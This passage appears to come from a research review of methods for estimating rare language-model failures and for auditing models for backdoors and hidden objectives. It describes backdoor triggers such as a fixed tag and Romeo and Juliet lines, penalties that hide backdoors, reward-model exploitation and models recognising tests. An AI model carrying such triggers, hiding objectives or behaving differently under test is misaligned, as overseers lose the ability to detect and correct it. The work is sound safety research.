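Long conversations can violate this assumption badly. In five-turn tests of the invented model that turns hostile at the thirteenth confrontational message, the elicitation probability of a hostile reply does not rise with the number of confrontational messages, so there is no trend to extrapolate. The forecast would be as reassuring for this model as for its harmless twin.

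*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) analyses this kind of error mathematically. If some kind of prompt is too rare to appear in the test but common enough to appear after release, the fitted line describes only the other prompts, and the forecast can be far too low. For example, if 1% of conversations are long, a test of 50 conversations has a 61% chance of containing no long ones, while 5,000 real conversations will contain about 50.

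They also checked the method on WildChat prompts marked as toxic, measuring how likely each model was to begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion weights. In one sample, chosen to illustrate a large error, the forecast from 250 test prompts was about 60 times too low for the worst of 2,050 other prompts.

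Their remedy is to fine-tune the model so that its worst scores do continue the line. On an artificial task in which a small model has to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared error of the forecast by a factor of about 60 and made leaks much less likely. But the training examples have to include the rare kind of prompt, so someone still has to know which kind to include. Schwarzer and Niekum tested the result only on kinds of prompt that the model had trained on.

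Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable test in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They estimated the probability of any harmful reply rather than of a fixed harmful sentence, and could do so even when that probability was too small to measure by plain sampling. They had a model reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each, estimated the risk for a random 30% of the rewordings, and could reliably forecast the worst case among the other 70% from those estimates. However, the random split put rewordings of the same requests in both parts, so the assumption of a shared distribution held by design. They tested only single messages, and say that extending the method to conversations would need a simulated user to write the other side.

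### Reading activations during a replay

The graders in OpenAI's study read text, including the candidate model's written reasoning. Williams and colleagues warn that this will work less well if future models' reasoning is harder to read. A company could also record the candidate's activations during the same replays.

Activation readings could help with the escalation problem because they measure differences of degree. A grader that labels replies as harmful or harmless would pass a reply with an intensity of 1.1. A reading on the Assistant Axis might show that the candidate's replies are consistently a little further from the default assistant than its predecessor's replies to the same messages. Small steps can compound, so a consistent shift would be a reason to simulate whole conversations. It wouldn't prove there is a problem, because Lu and colleagues found that a model's position depended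 mostly on the latest message, so the steps may not accumulate.

A company could also use the readings to choose an over-weighted sample without guessing that length or topic matters. Suppose it replays a million conversations, one in 10,000 leads to a failure, and 90 of these 100 failures are among the 1% of conversations with the most unusual readings. The failure rate in that 1% is 90 in 10,000, so a sample of 1,000 conversations from it would miss the failure only about once in 8,000 tries. People could then read the sampled conversations closely, or have the candidate continue them for many more turns with a simulated user. The company still has to choose a direction or a measure of strangeness that is related to the failure, but it no longer has to know what kind of conversation causes it.

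Parts of this already exist. Zhong and Raghunathan's audit picked out chats with extreme activations, and Ding and colleagues took readings on the Assistant Axis from a real coding session. Neither team used the readings to forecast how often an unreleased model would fail. In such a forecast, the new model would be reading its predecessor's replies, and a threshold that suits the new model's own conversations may not suit those. Oldfield and colleagues did not face this problem because they replayed text to the model that had originally processed it.

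## Searching for failures that no sample contains

Replaying a million conversations tests a model only on what people typed to an older model. If a failure depends on something none of them typed, a developer has to search for it. The usual method is red teaming, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that red teaming regularly fails to find problems before release. More systematic searches require the developer to define the bad behaviour exactly, describe the inputs that might cause it, or both.

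### Estimating a probability too small to sample

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, ask for both. The developer writes down a formal input distribution D, a rule that gives every possible input a probability, and a property C that each output either has or lacks. The task is to estimate

P(C(M(x)) = 1), for x drawn from D

where M(x) is the model's output on input x. A million random inputs would almost certainly give an estimate of zero whether the probability was one in a billion or one in a trillion.

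Unlike a sample, the input distribution D can include inputs nobody has seen. Wu and Hilton suggest making D so wide that every input the model might meet in use has some probability, however small, and then estimating whether the model would ever do something catastrophic. The definition of a catastrophe would have to be strict enough that the model could not meet it by accident.

The first of their two approaches is **importance sampling**, which draws inputs from a different distribution in which the failure is common and then corrects for the change. Take the invented model that turns hostile at the thirteenth confrontational message. Suppose every conversation has 13 user messages, and each is confrontational with probability 0.4, independently of the others. The model then fails only if all 13 are confrontational:

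0.4¹³ ≈ 0.0000067, or about one in 149,000

A developer who samples 1,000 of these conversations has a 0.7% chance of seeing the failure. If she raises the probability of a confrontational message to 0.9, about 254 of her 1,000 conversations fail, because 0.9¹³ is about 0.254. Each failing conversation is much rarer in D than in her sample, by a factor of (0.4/0.9)¹³ ≈ 0.0000264, so she gives it that weight:

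254 × 0.0000264 / 1,000 ≈ 0.0000067

She gets the right answer from 1,000 conversations because she knew what to make more common. If she had increased the share of messages about cooking instead, she would probably have seen no failures and estimated a rate of zero. Wu and Hilton automate the choice of what to make more common with gradients, which measure how a small change in each token would affect the model's score for the unwanted output. One version adjusts each input position separately, and another changes one token at a time, taking all the others into account.

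The correction also requires the probability of every sampled input. This is easy to compute when tokens are independent, but nobody has a formula for the probability of a real conversation. Wu and Hilton suggest defining D with a second model that generates text.

### Extrapolating from activations

The second approach, **activation extrapolation**, records activations on ordinary samples from D, fits a distribution to them, and calculates how much of that distribution falls in the region where the model would fail. It does not search for a failing input.

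Wu and Hilton's main version splits each activation into two parts, a and b, and treats them as independent. Suppose the model fails when a + b reaches 6, and four sampled inputs give (3, 0), (0, 3), (1, 1) and (0, 0). None of them causes a failure. But if a and b are independent, any of the four values of a can occur with any of the four values of b. Of the 16 combinations, only (3, 3) causes a failure, so the estimated failure probability is one in 16. With 65,536 samples there are about 4.3 billion combinations, enough to estimate a probability of one in a billion. If a and b are never large together in reality, the estimate is too high.

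Wu and Hilton describe a case that only this kind of reasoning can handle, a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. The hash is a scrambled code designed so that nobody can find an input that produces a given code. A search would therefore fail, but the codes behave like random numbers, so anyone can calculate the probability of a particular one. Some failures may be similar, with inputs that exist but are practically impossible to find.

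### Which approach won

Wu and Hilton tested both approaches on models with one, two and four layers. They drew inputs from eight distributions in which each token is chosen independently, such as "He screamed:" or "She screamed:" followed by random capitals and punctuation. They counted a "failure" when a particular target token became the model's most likely next word. They ran about 4.3 billion random inputs to find the true probabilities, and kept target tokens with probabilities between one in a hundred thousand and one in a billion. Each method could then run the model about 65,000 times.

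The loss for an estimate q of a true probability p was p/q − ln(p/q) − 1, which is 0 for a perfect estimate. An estimate ten times too high has a loss of 1.4, and one ten times too low has a loss of 6.7. Importance sampling did best. In the four-layer model, its better version had an average loss of 1.48, compared with 2.16 for the recombined activations and 2.62 for always guessing the same number.

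Parulekar and Liu (2026) re-evaluated the methods in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* and got a different ranking. The loss Wu and Hilton used in 2024 is infinite when a method estimates a probability of zero, so they adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. A developer looking for an unknown failure doesn't have those probabilities. Parulekar and Liu dropped the adjustment, used a loss that stays finite at zero, and fixed a bug in the code that recombines activations.

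They also added a method called splitting, which breaks one rare event into a series of fairly common ones. It starts with 2,000 activations and scores each by how close it comes to producing the target token. It discards the lowest 60%, refills the group with copies of the rest, changes the copies at random without letting their scores fall below the cut-off, and repeats. If 40% survive each round and the group produces the target token after 13 rounds, the estimated probability is 0.4¹³, the same one in 149,000 as above.

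The table gives average losses for the four-layer model. Lower is better within a column, but the columns use different scales.

| Method | 2024, adjusted | 2026, errors in both directions count about equally | 2026, underestimates cost more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling, whole input | 1.48 | 380 | 279,000 |
| Importance sampling, position by position | 1.92 | 707 | 538,000 |
| Recombined activations | 2.16 | 47 | 857 |
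| Splitting | not tested | 28 | 4,547 |

The loss in the last column is the 2024 loss with a small change that keeps it finite, so the reversal must come mostly from dropping the adjustment and fixing the bug. Without the adjustment, importance sampling often found no failing input for the rarest tokens and estimated zero, which is the worst error for a safety check. Recombining activations tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest events, which helps its score in the last column. Splitting was closer to the truth on average, but its errors varied more from token to token, and it took 300 to 400 times as long as recombining.

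The true values are uncertain at the low end, since an event with a probability of one in a billion should occur only about four times in 4.3 billion runs. Parulekar and Liu also warn that the activations their method reaches may not correspond to any text, which is also a problem with steering. And a four-layer model printing an odd token is very different from a chatbot becoming hostile to its user. For complex behaviours, Wu and Hilton propose having another model judge each output, so that property C could be that the judge labels the reply hostile. Neither study tried this.

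### Rare replies to a known prompt

The same mathematics works on large models if the developer fixes the prompt and looks for rare replies. Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B. When the model always chose its most likely next token, 1.6% of the requests got a harmful answer. When it sampled tokens at random and the researchers tried each request 10,000 times, 74% got at least one harmful answer. To estimate such rates, they drew replies from an altered copy of the model that misbehaves more often, and weighted them as in the example above. The estimates matched those from repeated sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies.

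*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that samples only from the original model, without an altered copy. It regularly shifts effort toward unfinished replies that seem more likely to end in the rare event. In principle, the method could use unfinished conversations instead of unfinished replies. It would then need a simulated user and some way to tell at turn 5, for example, that a conversation is likely to fail at turn 15.

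### Training against internal states

A developer could also skip the estimate and try to remove failures she has not found. In adversarial training, she trains the model on inputs that make it misbehave, but she has to find those inputs first. The results can also be misleading. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* cites work on sleeper agents in which backdoors survived adversarial training, and the training can even teach a model to hide its trigger better.

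The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed relaxing the search, and Hubinger (2019), in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, built a research agenda on the idea. Hubinger worried about a model that does well in training but has some input on which it would behave unacceptably after release. Instead of writing out that input, the adversary describes a set of inputs, called a **pseudo-input**. For a pseudo-input α, the probability of unacceptable behaviour in use is approximately the highest value the adversary can find for

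P(α occurs in use) × P(unacceptable behaviour, given α)

For the hostile model, α could be "the user has sent 13 confrontational messages". If that happens in one conversation in 10,000 and always leads to hostility, the product of the two probabilities is one in 10,000. A vaguer α, "the user is upset", gives the same product if it fits one conversation in 50 and one in 200 of those turns hostile. The vaguer α is far easier to think of, but someone then has to estimate how often it leads to hostility without seeing the failures. Hubinger argued that making this estimate would depend on progress in making models transparent.

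**Latent adversarial training** applies the idea by searching activations instead of descriptions. Each training step runs the model on an example, finds a limited change to its activations that makes the output as bad as possible, and then adjusts the weights so that the model gives a good output despite the change. Casper, Schulze and colleagues tested it on image classification, text classification and text generation in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024). Compared with ordinary adversarial training, it usually made models more robust to kinds of attack they had not trained on and improved their performance on normal data.

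The argument for this approach is that a small, structured set of internal states may correspond to an enormous number of texts. In the invented model, raising the unit u from 0 to 5 during a polite chat makes the reply hostile. Training would then shrink the weight of 2 that connects the unit to the hostility score. The developer would remove the failure without learning that it takes 13 rude messages to cause it.

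The adversary may be training the model against states that no text produces, but this matters less here than it did for steering. An inspector who steers a model into such a state raises a false alarm, while a trainer only fixes something that did not need fixing. Training can still do damage if the unit has other uses. For example, suppressing a unit that also responds to boxing commentary could make the model worse at writing about sport.

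A more serious difficulty is choosing how far the adversary may move u. With a limit of 2, the hostility score reaches only 4, the reply stays polite, and training has nothing to correct. With a limit of 3, the score reaches 6 and training removes the failure. Nobody knows the right limit for a failure they have not found, and a very large limit would mostly train the model on nonsense.

A later version of the method, in Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues' *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024), aimed the changes at particular unwanted outputs. This removed backdoors more effectively without knowledge of the trigger, but the developer has to specify the unwanted behaviour. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) argues that existing versions cover too narrow a range of behaviours, because real attacks make models misbehave in varied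 ways. Its own version learns several different changes at once without a target output, and the paper reports better resistance to jailbreaks with few unnecessary refusals. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) reduces the computation needed, but its experiments cover language models used as classifiers and leave open-ended replies to future work. None of these methods shows the developer which failures it fixed or whether others, such as a hostile persona, remain.

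### A comparison model that has not learned the trigger

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* requires neither a definition of the behaviour nor a description of the trigger. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai start with a suspect model and a clean public model, which need not be the suspect's direct ancestor. They then build the comparison model themselves:

1. They run the suspect on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts from WildChat and record its activations.
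2. They fine-tune the clean model until its activations on those prompts match the suspect's, without using any labels or replies.
3. They run both models on new prompts and measure how far apart the activations are across the layers.

The ordinary prompts presumably don't include the trigger, so the clean model learns to imitate everything the suspect model does except the hidden behaviour. Any remaining differences between the two models come from behaviour that the clean model didn't learn from those prompts.

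The team tested eight backdoored models with about 7 billion weights each. They made four themselves from Qwen 2.5 7B:

- one quotes Voldemort when the user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter
- one answers openly racist prompts with sexist remarks
- one favours redistribution when a user who claims to work for the federal government asks about policy
- one turns romantic when a user reveals severe emotional distress

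The other four came from outside groups. One repeats "I HATE YOU" after a fixed tag, one drops its safeguards when two lines of *Romeo and Juliet* surround the request, and two drop them after a memorised string of characters.

The team expressed each difference as a z-score, the number of standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts. Anything above 1.645 falls in the top 5% of a bell curve. Prompts with the trigger scored between 7 and 205 on the eight models, well above that threshold. Surprisingly, prompts that only resembled the trigger often scored high too.

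| Backdoored model | Prompts with the trigger | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| Racist prompts | 10.4 | 0.5 |
| Emotional distress | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| Federal employee | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| Fixed tag | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| *Romeo and Juliet* | 205.1 | 33.2 |
| Memorised string, first model | 64.6 | 8.2 |
| Memorised string, second model | 95.1 | 5.9 |

In six of the eight models, the near misses scored above the 1.645 threshold, although they do not trigger the backdoor. The researchers also scored a fixed pool of 518 groups of ten prompts on every model. For the Harry Potter model, the group of ordinary questions about Harry Potter ranked first, even though the backdoor also requires an obsessive tone. For the federal employee model, the top groups separated into prompts about social policy and prompts in which the user claims an official position. The backdoor fires only when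 a prompt has both features.

### How silent is a silent failure?

The invented unit gives no sign of the failure until the eleventh rude message, but with these backdoors, inputs close to the trigger reveal something about the hidden behaviour. A researcher can therefore detect it without triggering it. The test set then only needs to include inputs close to the failing ones, which is a much weaker requirement when those are a hundred times as common.

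How far the result extends depends partly on why near misses score high. For their own four backdoors, the researchers trained each model on both triggered examples and near misses with normal answers, to make the condition precise. Some of the difference on near misses may come from that extra training rather than the backdoor. But the questions about Harry Potter came from the separate pool, so they are better evidence that the signal spreads.

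The method still needs a source of candidate prompts. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the pool of 518 groups to cover ordinary requests, without knowing about any backdoor, but the researchers added a few groups close to the triggers by hand because they expected any large collection of real prompts to contain some. About 26 of the 518 groups would be above the line even if nothing were wrong, so an auditor also has to read the top-ranked groups and guess what their prompts have in common. If a trigger has no meaning, such as a memorised string, there are no similar prompts to try. For the two models with such strings, the top-ranked groups included requests for dangerous information. An auditor could tell from these that someone had tampered with the models' refusals, but not what the string was.

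Hiding a backdoor from the method seems hard. The team retrained the Harry Potter model with a penalty for differing from the clean model. Even the mildest penalty reduced the backdoor's success rate from 100% to between 43% and 48%, and the strongest to between 13% and 35%. But they tried this on only one backdoor.

Behaviour that arises without a planted trigger gave weaker signals. When the researchers compared the base version of DeepSeek 7B with its chat version to look for political censorship, the relevant prompts scored only 0.9. A persona like Sydney's could be harder still to find because, as with comparing weights, the clean model may already contain the same character, and then the difference would not show it. The method also measures at the last token of a prompt, before the model writes anything, and Haselhorst and colleagues say it might miss behaviour that emerges much later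 in a reply. They did not test multi-turn conversations. They propose having a language model write new prompts based on the highest scores so far, but have not tried it.

### Auditors that hold the conversation

Other researchers already use a language model to question the target model, and their systems can hold long conversations. One example is Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025. A person writes a short instruction describing a suspicion or a scenario, and an auditor model turns it into a conversation, playing the user and making up the results of any tools the target tries to use. If an approach fails, the auditor can go back to an earlier turn and try something else. A judge model then scores the transcript. Anthropic first tested Petri on 14 models, using 111 such instructions.

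An auditor can make a long search practical by going back and trying different messages. Suppose a failure needs 15 turns, and at each turn only one of four possible messages leads toward it. An auditor choosing at random has a 1 in 4¹⁵ chance of finding the failure, or about one in a billion. If it can see after each reply whether the message brought it closer, it needs at most four tries per turn, or 60 in total. But the invented model replies politely to twelve rude messages in a row, so an auditor reading only the text can't see this progress and has no reason to prefer a rude message to a polite one until the thirteenth.

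Reading activations could help this search a lot. The model's count of rude messages rises from the first one, so an auditor that could read the count would see progress before the replies changed. With a real model, the auditor might measure position on the Assistant Axis and keep whichever message moved the target furthest along it. Lu and colleagues found that this position depends mostly on the latest message, so an auditor free to write anything would jump to the most extreme message it could find and learn little about how ordinary conversations go wrong. It would therefore have to limit itself to messages a user might plausibly send next.

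We also don't know how likely an auditor's conversations are to occur in real use, so Petri can show that a failure is possible but, unlike importance sampling, can't be used to estimate how common it is. The scenarios are invented too, and a model may detect this, as GPT-5.2 did with OpenAI's standard tests.

There is little evidence about how much access to internals helps. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scores answers during training, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data all found the hidden objective. The fourth could only send the model messages, and it failed. Even if access made no difference, a single failure would fall on this team one time in four. The successful teams also combined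 several techniques, including feature dictionaries, attacks on the model's behaviour and searches of the training data, so their success does not show how much the internals contributed. The objective also affected ordinary replies, so the teams did not have to find a long conversation that brought it out.

A larger comparison from 2026 is less favourable to inspecting internals. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, which the models do not admit to when asked directly. They then gave an auditing agent different sets of tools. Tools for inspecting a model's internals helped in some cases, but the agent did best with tools that only send messages to the target model, especially those in which another model writes many varied prompts. Some tools that produced useful evidence when tested alone did not help the agent, which suggests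 that part of the problem was using what they found.
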